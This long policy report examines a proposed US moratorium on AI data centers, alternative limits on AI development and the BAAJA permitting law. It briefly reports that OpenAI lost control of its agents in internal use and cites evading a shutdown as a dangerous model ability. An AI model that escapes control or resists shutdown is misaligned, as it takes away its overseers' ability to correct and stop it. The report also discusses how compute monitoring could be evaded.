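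However, many advanced chips still reach China despite American controls on their sale. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, though the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's total compute. The Trump administration has also allowed some sales. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that a January rule could permit exports of up to one million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a million of them would increase China's compute by roughly half.

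The Act would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. China would therefore have a harder time buying American chips than it does now, even while construction in the United States was halted.

Construction could also move to friendlier countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that America's largest technology companies are spending about $670 billion on compute this year, out of almost $1 trillion that companies and governments are spending on data centers worldwide. Without an export ban, some of that $670 billion would probably go to new sites in Europe, Asia or the Persian Gulf. Building abroad has its own security risks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see data centers as a way to hurt a rival.

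The export ban would make such a move difficult, but American companies could still rent computers already installed abroad. The ban may also miss some new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and most of these chips could go straight from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia without passing through the United States. The US government already controls some foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology, but the bill has no explicit rule for them. The Commerce Department would need to apply its existing rules much more widely, possibly against the wishes of close allies.

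A data center's location doesn't determine whose AI benefits from it. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind the U.S. advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

Much of the disagreement about China depends on how much compute matters to AI progress. If better algorithms account for nearly all progress, a halt would delay AI only slightly, and the United States would keep most of its lead. If compute is decisive, a halt would slow American companies considerably, but China's shortage of chips would slow it too. Opponents cannot consistently argue both that a halt would do almost nothing to slow AI and that it would give China the lead.

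Still, losing the lead even briefly could matter if AI is improving very quickly. An agreement with China to slow down together would address this risk directly and meet Amodei's condition. The Moratorium Act does not require the president to seek one.

### Whether the time would go to safety

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three things that make advanced AI safer: learning how to build it safely, measuring how risky it is, and being able to hold back when necessary. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. A construction halt would help only with holding back, and the value of the delay would depend on how people used it.

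The Act provides no money for safety research. Safety researchers also need compute for their experiments, and if it became scarce, companies might cut that work before they cut products that earn money. Congress could use the pause to write strong rules, but only one of the Act's eight conditions, federal approval of AI products, is about whether AI models are safe. That condition applies before a product's release, so it would not directly cover what companies do with models internally, which is where OpenAI lost control of its agents.

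### Rules aimed at AI itself

Sanders has since asked for more direct limits. In August he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, urging them to pause AI development and warning that lawmakers would step in if they did not (Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026)). In September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

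This bill would do much more about the AI behavior that worries its sponsors. The new agency would monitor the most advanced models at every stage, including before release, and could require companies to remove dangerous abilities such as evading a shutdown. The government would also have to pursue international agreements, which Hassabis and Amodei had made a condition of slowing down.

The bill to ban superintelligence also has drafting problems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some current models arguably already do. A court might decide that the permanent ban covers products millions of people use, even though the sponsors seem to want only a temporary pause for today's technology.

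A direct limit also has to be based on something measurable. Lawmakers have often used the number of calculations in a training run, as California did with its threshold of 10^26. Kaplan's figures show that powerful models can easily fall below such a threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figures "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that depend on tracking compute, since developers with smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to build dangerous models. Another user replied that the figure applied to most of the year's Claude models but not necessarily to the most capable ones.

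OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to go beyond a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan wants to work with other companies on shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make a model much more capable without crossing the limit.

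*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting what companies do with the compute they have. In its example, the share used for research on making AI more capable falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Companies could keep selling their products, and the limit would start to work without waiting for a shortage of data centers. They would have to record every job their chips run, and would have a strong incentive to mislabel some of them. Dean and Larsen concede that basic records would not be enough, but think stronger audits could keep the error to around 6%.

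| Measure | What it would limit | How companies might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium Act | New compute in the United States | Use existing sites more intensively |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development of advanced AI | Train models in secret or dispute the definition |
| Pretraining loss, as Pachocki proposed | How good a model is after its first stage of training | Improve it in the second stage |
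| Compute shares, as Dean and Larsen proposed | Research on more capable AI | Mislabel the research |

The halt has one practical advantage over the other measures in the table, which is that it is easier to verify. A large building site is visible from the air and a 200-megawatt power connection is hard to hide, but an inspector looking at a running data center cannot tell whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A halt might therefore be a useful backup to direct rules, because a company that broke those rules would have less compute to do it with.

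Amodei has also proposed principles for AI legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slowing down the most advanced development. None is a limit on data centers. Both Anthropic and its rivals would have to follow such rules, and a company that already leads could benefit if everyone slowed down together.

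David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants to stop AI development altogether but thinks a moratorium on data centers "isn't enough". In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) proposes that manufacturers stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. New data centers could then open without helping anyone build more capable AI, and even stolen chips would be useless for training. Governments would still have to deal with existing chips. Krueger and 26 colleagues estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of them. Stanford HAI counts 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so the remaining 0.1% would be about 17,000, enough to perform 10^26 calculations in roughly six months.

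## Local and state bans, and the case for a national rule

Towns, counties and states have a lot of power over where companies put data centers, though no town can control how companies train AI models. By late 2026, hundreds of these governments had used that power. Their pauses have delayed few projects so far, mostly because the pauses have gaps that the Moratorium Act would close.

### What towns, counties and states can do

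The main local power over data centers is zoning, which sets what people can build in each part of a town or county. Where zoning allows data centers "by right", a developer that follows the standard rules can build without a council vote. In September, Prince William County in Virginia was moving to end by-right development, according to the weekly newsletter briefing *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026). In the same week, Woodford County became the first county in Kentucky to ban data centers permanently.

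Local governments can also prohibit existing sites from expanding. Where state law rules out a ban, AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* suggests writing local goals into the approval process, so that officials can reject projects that don't meet them.

A local moratorium usually works by halting applications. Edmond, Oklahoma, has stopped accepting applications for the rezoning and building permits a company would need to build, expand or operate a data center. On 9 November its council voted 5–0 to extend the pause until 30 June 2027, to give officials more time to study possible rules (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

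States issue many of the air and water permits, regulate retail electricity rates and decide on state tax breaks. They also decide how much power local governments have:

- West Virginia took away its counties' power to zone or regulate data centers in April 2025. Rick Handley, a county commissioner there for 30 years, told the National Association of Counties (NACo) that he had "never seen local authority taken away like this". NACo's *County leaders push for a voice in data center regulation authority* (2026) adds that Texas counties have little control either.
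- South Dakota considered a statewide moratorium but instead let local governments ban or regulate data centers themselves, according to CPE's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*
- Pennsylvania requires a local government's consent before the state will issue permits. Developers must also pay for their own energy infrastructure and meet binding environmental standards, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

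### How many bans there are

The latest count is from October, when Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported more than 300 local moratoriums. Other counts range from 55 to over 530, because they date from different months and measure different things:

| Count | Date in 2026 | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnected, an investor's newsletter | April | Active moratoriums | 55 |
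| Interconnected | Early August | Active moratoriums | 183 |
| National League of Cities | August | Local governments that adopted or tried to adopt a moratorium or ban | At least 76 |
| Heatmap | August | Local laws that ban or restrict data centers | Over 530 |
| Tom's Hardware | October | Local moratoriums | Over 300 |

Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites Heatmap's total, which is the highest because it includes laws that restrict data centers without banning or pausing them. The league's total is probably too low, as Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) acknowledges.

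The two most easily compared counts, from Interconnected's *fear of ai bubble could pop the bubble*, show the number of active moratoriums more than tripling in about four months. Urbano reported eight new moratoriums in one week of September. At that rate, the total would have grown from 183 in early August to about 270 by mid-October, so the October figure is plausible.

### Statewide pauses

New York was the first state to adopt a pause. Its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits in early June (Dalban, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause on projects of more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate. Large projects, including data centers, with a combined demand of more than 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid (Data Center Watch,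 *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026).

Maine would have been the first state with a ban if Governor Janet Mills had not vetoed its bill. She objected that it did not exempt a project already under development, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*.

Oregon's pause is narrower. The state had already frozen data center projects on state land, and on 9 October it stopped issuing them air and water-discharge permits until July 2027. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) describe that freeze in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, a report for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction.

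At least 15 states had moratorium bills by early September, but few were likely to pass soon, according to Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026). Bisnow, a real estate news site, reports that one of the longest proposed pauses, in Oklahoma, would stop data centers of 100 megawatts or more until November 2029. New Hampshire lawmakers rejected a one-year pause, but Republican Governor Kelly Ayotte later said she would propose one in her next budget. New Hampshire has almost no data centers, so the state would lose very little from a pause.

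### What happened in Texas

Texas is a much bigger test, because SemiAnalysis expects it to provide close to 30% of the country's new data center capacity in 2028.

On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the state's grid and halted approvals until it was finished (Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Developers that planned to generate their own power could still seek air permits for their plants. On 21 September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*).

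Critics said the pause did not stop all permitting. The advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker counted 35 permitting actions by state regulators in the weeks after Abbott's order (Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The state's environmental agency said it was following the order (Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). Both accounts could be true, since a permitting action is not necessarily a final approval.

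Rains (2026) reported in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that the agency was reviewing data center permits again by 18 November. The freeze on environmental permits had lasted about eight weeks. The grid operator's audit was not due until 10 December, and the legislature's next regular session starts in January, so regulators restarted before lawmakers could write new rules. They also restarted within 15 days of Abbott's election defeat, which fits Gina Hinojosa's complaint that the pause was an election ploy but doesn't prove it.

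Texas Governor-elect Hinojosa promised a moratorium until the legislature gives communities a voice, protects households from higher electricity bills and ends tax incentives for data centers. Her moratorium, like the one in the Moratorium Act, would end when lawmakers met certain conditions, but the Texas legislature could meet her three in one session. If she began the pause in January and lifted it when the session ends on 31 May, it would last four to five months. Waiting for the new laws to take effect in late summer would add about three more.

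### How much the local pauses have stopped

Local pauses have led to a ban in Groton, an abandoned project in Oldham County and a lawsuit in Chatham County, but most projects have avoided them. SemiAnalysis checked each project in areas with moratoriums and concluded in October that only three, with about 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, were likely to face delays. That was 11% of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in those areas, excluding the Texas pause. In September, it had estimated 1.5 out of 20 gigawatts.

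According to Tom's Hardware, the moratoriums tend to miss "the site, the permit, or the timeline". Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes how some governments now adopt pauses before anyone has proposed a data center, so there may be nothing to stop. Projects that already have their permits can often continue, and a pause that ends in June may not delay a developer who doesn't need a permit until next autumn.

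The Moratorium Act would close all three gaps because it would apply everywhere, stop projects that already had permits and have no end date. It would therefore affect construction far more than local pauses have. Barkin and colleagues estimate that roughly three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts of capacity due in 2027 in the 20 largest state markets is already under construction. Local pauses rarely stop those projects, but the Act would halt the AI data centers among them.

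Local opposition can also stop projects without a moratorium, for example when a council refuses to rezone a farm. Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that opponents blocked or delayed between April and June, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Some delays may last only a few months, so the total doesn't show how much construction was stopped permanently.

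### Whether blocked projects move elsewhere

One of the main arguments for a national halt is that a project blocked in one place can move to another. The AI Now Institute says developers sometimes respond to local opposition by choosing nearby districts with weaker protections. It cites a data center project that met resistance in Memphis and "was moved across the state line" to Mississippi.

AI Now cites a January 2026 news report about a $20 billion data center that xAI planned to build in Mississippi. The example is weaker than it sounds because xAI expanded across the state line without leaving Memphis, where it still runs Colossus 2. The company also had reasons besides local opposition, including a site for a power plant close to its existing data centers.

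The regulation of xAI's turbines shows how much rules can differ between neighbors. In July 2025 the health department for Memphis and its county issued xAI a permit for 15 turbines at the company's first data center, while Mississippi's regulator required no permit for its turbines in Southaven. People in Memphis may breathe some of the pollution from Southaven, but they can't vote for the Mississippi officials who made that decision.

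There is little evidence on how common displacement is. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) reports that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new facilities are going to rural ones. Bans may have pushed some projects out of cities, but rural land is also cheaper and has more room for a large campus. Measuring displacement would require tracking blocked projects to see how many their developers built elsewhere. The SemiAnalysis figures suggest that moratoriums alone have displaced few projects so far, because they have blocked so few.

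As bans spread, they could protect the places that adopt them but send more projects to counties that have no power to refuse. A developer turned away by one county can usually try the next, but if a whole region bans data centers, the developer has to look much farther away or give up.

### The argument for acting nationally

Even if few projects move, a local ban can't protect people from the effects of data centers built elsewhere. Loudoun County, Virginia, collects $1.3 billion a year in tax revenue from data centers, about 40% of its budget, according to NACo. Demand from those data centers helps push up the capacity price that utilities pay across much of PJM's 13-state grid. If New Jersey refused every new data center, its households would still pay for the demand in Virginia, without receiving any of the tax revenue.

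This also weakens a county's reasons to reject a data center. Officials who expect one to open somewhere in the region anyway may decide to take the tax revenue, since their residents will share the higher power costs either way. If every county reasons like this, the region could end up with more data centers than most of its residents want, a problem that a common rule would remove.

How wide that rule needs to be depends on the harm:

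| Harm | How far it spreads | Who could deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The surrounding neighborhood | Towns and counties |
| Strain on water supplies | A water system or river basin | States, or several states together |
| Smog and fine particles | Across county and state lines | States and federal regulators |
| Higher capacity prices | A regional grid | The grid operator and federal regulators |
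| Greenhouse gases | The whole world | National governments |
| Unsafe AI models | The whole world | National governments |

Supporters of a national rule have a good case on power prices, emissions and AI itself, because those harms cross state lines, and a weak one on noise, which is local. But a harm that crosses state lines doesn't necessarily call for a moratorium, since a federal pollution limit or a new rule for PJM's auctions would also apply in more than one state.

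The other argument for federal action is that local bans aren't an option for many residents. West Virginia's counties have no power over data centers and receive only 30% of the tax revenue from them, which they split between county services and schools. A national halt would protect residents whose state won't let their county refuse data centers. A state law like South Dakota's would also protect them, if West Virginia's legislature were willing to pass one.

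### The argument for leaving it to states and localities

The strength of local rules is that they can vary with local conditions. A data center may be a poor use of water in Phoenix and a reasonable one in a wet county with a spare power plant. Ayotte said it made no sense to put one in New Hampshire, but Loudoun would face a budget shortfall if its data centers disappeared. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told CPE that states with moratoriums could miss out on investment, well-paid jobs and tax revenue. Those losses would matter most to places with few other offers of investment.

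States also have more experience with the subject. Zoning has been mainly a local power for about a century, and the Federal Power Act, which gives federal regulators authority over wholesale electricity, leaves retail sales to the states. NACo's *Data center legislation surges as states shift from incentives to oversight* (2026) counts 97 state laws on large data centers between 2024 and 2026. If Pennsylvania's rules turn out badly, other states can learn from them, whereas a mistake in a national halt would affect the whole country at once.

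Supporters of a halt can fairly reply that states haven't always acted in time. CalMatters reported in October that California cities had passed or proposed at least 26 bans, moratoriums or resolutions since June, as state regulation failed to keep up (*California cities pull the plug on data centers*, 2026).

Congress can probably override state and local decisions on data centers, but it can't make state and local officials enforce a moratorium. The Supreme Court has held several times, most recently in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), that the federal government may not order states to carry out federal policy. The Moratorium Act avoids this problem by forbidding the construction itself. A county could keep issuing data center permits, but companies could not legally use them. Congress couldn't require the county's building inspectors to report illegal construction, so federal officials would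 have to look for it themselves.

The Act would also prevent communities from approving new data centers during the halt, even if every resident voted for one, though they could still reject them. One of its eight conditions would give affected communities the power to approve or reject a project once the halt ended.

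## Federal measures that stop short of a halt

Congress can set national rules for data centers without stopping construction, and it has now done so. On 3 December 2026, sixteen days after the moratorium press conference, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The new law speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects and makes large data centers pay more toward the electricity grid. Members of Congress have also proposed several narrower measures. This table runs roughly from the mildest to the strictest:

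| Measure | What it requires | Data centers covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | States must consider standards for who pays | Those that each state decides to cover | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate |
| BAAJA | Data centers pay for the transmission they need | Large data centers | Law |
| GRID Savings Act | Data centers pay the grid costs related to them | 150 MW or more | Not law |
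| GRID Act | Data centers use their own power and stay off the grid | New sites of 20 MW or more | Not law |
| Public land amendment | No data centers on public land | Any site on public land | Never adopted |

None of the five measures addresses the safety of AI models or job losses from AI, so they offer nothing to moratorium supporters who care mainly about those problems.

### Asking states to act

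The Ratepayer Protection Act would require states to consider standards to stop data centers from shifting their costs onto other customers, but states could reject those standards. Congress has taken this approach with state regulators since the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978. A state that gives data centers a discount could therefore keep it after considering the standards.

The House passed the ratepayer protection bill in September. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, expected the bill to "largely reinforce" states' growing adoption of special rates for very large customers. Senate Democrats blocked the bill, calling it toothless. Their objection had some merit, because the states most willing to adopt the standards are probably the ones that need them least.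 The bill might still have helped with electricity bills in states where regulators had not yet looked at the issue, but it would have done nothing about water, pollution or noise.

### Making data centers pay, or keeping them off the grid

The GRID Savings Act would require data centers of 150 megawatts or more to pay the grid costs related to them, and a state could not simply decline to charge them. The threshold would exclude most projects, since those 350.org counted in July averaged about 47 megawatts. It would also exclude a group of four 100-megawatt sites, which can strain a grid as much as one 400-megawatt site. The bill would still cover the largest campuses, which account for a big share of the new demand. Like the Ratepayer Protection Act, it would help only with electricity bills.

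The GRID Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, goes much further. It would require new data centers of 20 megawatts or more to supply their own power and stay off the grid. A data center can pay for all the electricity it uses and still push up the market price for everyone, a problem that cost rules often don't address. Keeping these data centers off the grid would help with that, and would also remove them from the demand forecasts behind PJM's capacity prices.

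But the data center would still need power, and a developer in a hurry would probably burn gas. *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) cites a BloombergNEF estimate that completing all the gas plants now planned for data center sites would raise US power emissions about 10% above their 2025 level. The GRID Act would encourage more of these plants. Over the summer, the Environmental Protection Agency also exempted "islanded" power sources, such as gas plants that serve only a data center, from some rules on pollutants that cause acid rain.

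People in Southaven, Mississippi, already live near a plant like this and complain about smog and noise. The GRID Act could make things worse for them unless Congress also strictly limited the plants' emissions. It could also cost other customers money, because a data center that stays off the grid does not help pay for existing lines. The data center would also compete with utilities for gas and turbines, which could raise the cost of everyone's electricity.

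### A ban on public land

Oregon's Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, wanted to amend BAAJA to ban data centers on public land. They delayed the final Senate vote by pushing for this and other amendments, but Republicans did not agree to guarantee votes on them, and the bill passed without any amendments from rank-and-file senators, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026).

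A ban on data centers on public land would be the strictest of the five measures wherever it applied, but it would affect few projects, because the vast majority are on private land. That could change, since the Energy Department chose four of its own sites in 2025, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centers and new power plants. A ban might not cover that kind of land, however. Keeping data centers off public land would protect the wildlife, water and air nearby, but it would do little about electricity bills or greenhouse gases, because a developer could build on neighboring private land and connect to the same grid.

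### How BAAJA speeds up projects

Four senators introduced the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (BAAJA) on 30 September: Republicans Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Mike Lee of Utah, and Democrats Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island. They lead the Senate's energy and environment committees. The bill's official record lists well over a hundred sections of the US Code, on subjects from mining to historic preservation (U.S. Senate, 2026).

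The most important is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to consider a project's environmental effects and hear from the public before approving it. The process often takes five years or more, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Most data centers on private land need little or no federal approval, so NEPA affects them mainly through their power supply, such as a transmission line that crosses a national forest or a pipeline to a gas plant.

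BAAJA sets tighter deadlines for these reviews and drops them for projects with limited federal involvement. Opponents generally have 150 days to challenge an approval in court, where previously they often had up to six years. The version introduced in September also set one-year permit deadlines for more than 40 types of energy project and prevented judges from halting most projects while an agency corrected a faulty review, according to Skeete's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a summary for the civics site TeenCivics. The sponsors replaced the text in November, but the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich, Whitehouse, Capito, Lee Release Substitute Amendment* describes the changes as clarifications and technical edits, so both provisions probably survived in some form.

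The limit on judges could make winning in court much less useful to people fighting a project. Suppose they prove that an agency ignored the damage a pipeline would do to a river. Previously, a judge could cancel the approval, which would usually stop construction until the agency had done the review properly. If construction can continue while the agency redoes the review, the company may finish the pipeline before the agency is done, and winning the case will not have protected the river.

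The law also makes permits harder to revoke. A project that already has a permit will keep it "absent extraordinary circumstances, violations of law, or court order", according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*. Geman (2026) explains in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* that this was a priority for renewable energy companies and for Democrats angry at the Trump administration's treatment of clean energy. But it also protects fossil fuel projects, so a future president will find it harder to cancel a gas pipeline that Trump's officials approved.

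The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity, gains more authority to approve major transmission lines between states, and it can process applications while states are still doing their own reviews. Grid regions will also have to plan new lines together, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy*. States will find it harder to delay certain interstate lines or to challenge projects over water quality.

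### What data centers will pay under BAAJA

Utilities often spread the combined cost of new and old transmission lines across all their customers. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) says that under BAAJA, utilities must charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to lower what other customers pay. Large power users will help pay for the existing grid as well as for the upgrades they need.

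A simplified example shows why it matters that they pay for both. Suppose a utility's customers pay $500 million a year for transmission. A large data center then opens, accounts for a fifth of total demand, and needs new lines that cost $200 million a year:

| How the utility charges | Data center pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares all costs | $140 million | $560 million |
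| The data center pays only for the new lines | $200 million | $500 million |
| The data center pays for the new lines and a fifth of the old grid | $300 million | $400 million |

In the first case, other customers pay $60 million more than before the data center arrived. In the last, they pay $100 million less.

Goggin and colleagues at Grid Strategies, a power industry consultancy, estimate that BAAJA could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers, $35 billion more than current policy would. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures supported the work.

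The new rule also addresses a gap in existing regulation. In July, ratepayer advocates from five states complained that a FERC order on large power users in PJM had not dealt with who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

But transmission is only part of an electricity bill, and in the Texas modeling by Zhou and colleagues, higher wholesale prices cost households more. Heinrich says the law makes data centers pay for the energy they use, but paying for it would not stop their demand from raising market prices. State regulators also decide how most utilities divide the cost of their own power plants among customers. BAAJA offers states a set of further protections, the "Ratepayer Protection Floor", but like the Ratepayer Protection Act, it lets states choose whether to adopt them.

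The law may help more with wholesale prices by increasing the supply of cheap power. In *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills*, written for Rhodium Group, Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues (2026) modeled the law's main provisions, including faster development of transmission lines and pipelines, secure permits for wind projects, and the charges on data centers. They estimate that the average household's electricity bills will be $41 to $66 lower in 2035 than without the law, after inflation. Prices fall in at least 46 of the 48 states they modeled.

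That is roughly $3 to $6 a month, similar to the savings of about $4, before capacity payments, that the Dallas Fed's forecasts imply for a halt. The years and methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but BAAJA's savings will probably arrive later because companies still have to build the new lines and wind farms.

The estimate has weaknesses. Kolus and colleagues expect data centers to account for 61% to 70% of growth in electricity demand between 2025 and 2035, about twice the share that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's forecast implies for 2024 to 2030. If companies build fewer data centers than Rhodium expects, the charges on them will raise less money for everyone else. In one of Rhodium's scenarios, new pipelines increase gas exports, which temporarily raises gas prices in the 2030s and makes electricity more expensive in some states than it would be without the law.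 However, Kolus and colleagues did not model every provision, and they think the ones they left out would lower bills further.

### The votes in Congress

BAAJA went from its first vote to the president's signature in less than four weeks:

| Vote | Date | Result | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate procedural vote | 9 November | 73–25 | At least 20 votes in favor from Democrats and independents |
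| Senate passage | 19 November | 62–33 | 15 Democrats for, two Republicans against |
| House passage | 1 December | 249–176 | 46 Democrats for, most Democrats against |

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so at least 20 of the 73 senators who voted yes in the first vote must have come from the other side. By the final vote, Democratic support had fallen to 15. Senators often vote to advance a bill without promising to support it, and some may have been waiting for changes. Merkley complained that the sponsors had broken a promise of "a robust amendment process".

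Chuck Schumer was one of the 15. The day before, Food & Water Watch had told him to step down for pushing the bill. The two Republicans who voted no were Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Hawley, who wants a moratorium.

The 46 House Democrats who voted for the bill were a small minority of their party, according to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026). The other 203 votes in favor came almost entirely from Republicans. Republican leaders wanted to pass the bill before Democrats take control in January. Some Democrats wanted to wait and write a better bill, but several of the current bill's supporters doubted that Trump would sign such a bill.

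Many of the objections to BAAJA had little to do with the case for a moratorium. Hakeem Jeffries said some of the changes to NEPA had "gone way too far". Jared Huffman of California, the top Democrat on the Natural Resources Committee, called the bill the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history. Frank Pallone, who had endorsed a moratorium in June, said he feared that the bill would let immigration authorities build a detention center in New Jersey and would weaken protection for species along the Jersey Shore. Brittany Pettersen of Colorado did object to data centers, specifically those on public land.

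### Why people call it both a boost and a bill for data centers

The headlines about BAAJA seem to contradict each other. Blum writes in Fortune that Congress approved a law to "super charge data center growth", while ABC News emphasizes that the law will force data centers to pay for their energy.

Both descriptions are accurate. Most of the law is not about data centers, but Blum calls it "very much a data center bill" because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to building them. A developer with land, money and chips may still wait years for a grid connection. The law should shorten that wait for some developers by speeding up power lines, pipelines and power plants. The charges apply once the power is available.

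This is probably a good deal for large technology companies. The extra $35 billion that Goggin and colleagues expect data centers to pay is about 5% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 alone, and utilities will presumably collect it over several years. A billion-dollar building sitting idle until it gets power can easily cost its owner more than the new charges. The law will therefore probably lead to more data centers, with households paying less of the cost of connecting them.

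Having data centers cover their own costs does more for someone worried about electricity bills than for someone worried about pollution, water or AI. If companies still build more data centers, the power sector has to generate more electricity, and AI companies can get more compute sooner.

### Why environmentalists disagreed

Renewable energy companies and most large environmental groups usually want the same things from Congress, but they took opposite sides on BAAJA. The American Clean Power Association, the industry's main trade group, supported it, as did the oil and gas industry and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions. Earthjustice Action, the NAACP and the Environmental Integrity Project opposed it. Several tribal groups also opposed it because they feared agencies would not properly consult them about projects.

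Supporters argue that clean energy has the most to gain from new transmission. The best places for wind and solar power are often far from cities, so a wind farm may be useless without a long power line, while a gas plant can go almost anywhere with a pipeline. In *On the Bipartisan Affordability and Jobs Act*, Whitehouse (2026) expects the law to save Americans more than $10 billion a year on electricity and create over 100,000 jobs, most of them union. Rhodium's modeling partly supports the clean energy argument, because the savings are largest when renewables are cheapest and replace older fossil fuel plants.

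Opponents reply that the law speeds up gas projects too. Merkley said getting more renewable electricity to customers does not tackle climate change if the same bill promotes burning more fossil fuels. Jen Duggan of the Environmental Integrity Project expects the extra pollution from gas plants, pipelines and export terminals to outweigh the benefits of renewables. Sierra Club's *BAAJA Legislation Could Accelerate a Data Center Boom* warned that the bill could help the data center industry grow faster while weakening environmental safeguards.

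The law's early effects will depend largely on Trump's officials, who will run the federal agencies for two more years and favor fossil fuels. Whitehouse wants the law to produce more renewable energy, which Trump has not been keen to support, according to *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026). The day before the signing, the Environmental Protection Agency released a rule that sharply limits states' oversight of energy projects under the Clean Water Act. BAAJA's protection for existing permits should make it harder for the administration to cancel approved clean energy projects, but it cannot make officials support new ones.

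Environmental groups also have a practical reason to oppose limits on lawsuits, because suing is one of their main tools. The same kind of lawsuit can block a gas pipeline or a wind farm's power line, so people who expect most new projects to be clean are more likely to support limits than people who expect most to be fossil fuel projects.

### What BAAJA leaves to states and towns

BAAJA does little to stop a town from rejecting a data center. The law leaves most state and local permitting powers in place, and developers on private land still need approval from both levels of government. Mariel Nanasi, whose group is fighting Oracle's data center project in New Mexico, told Liu and colleagues that opponents can still block many destructive projects. Tony Mendoza, a Sierra Club lawyer challenging gas plants that would power Meta's Louisiana campus, said the law would not slow local campaigns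 and that his case relies heavily on state law.

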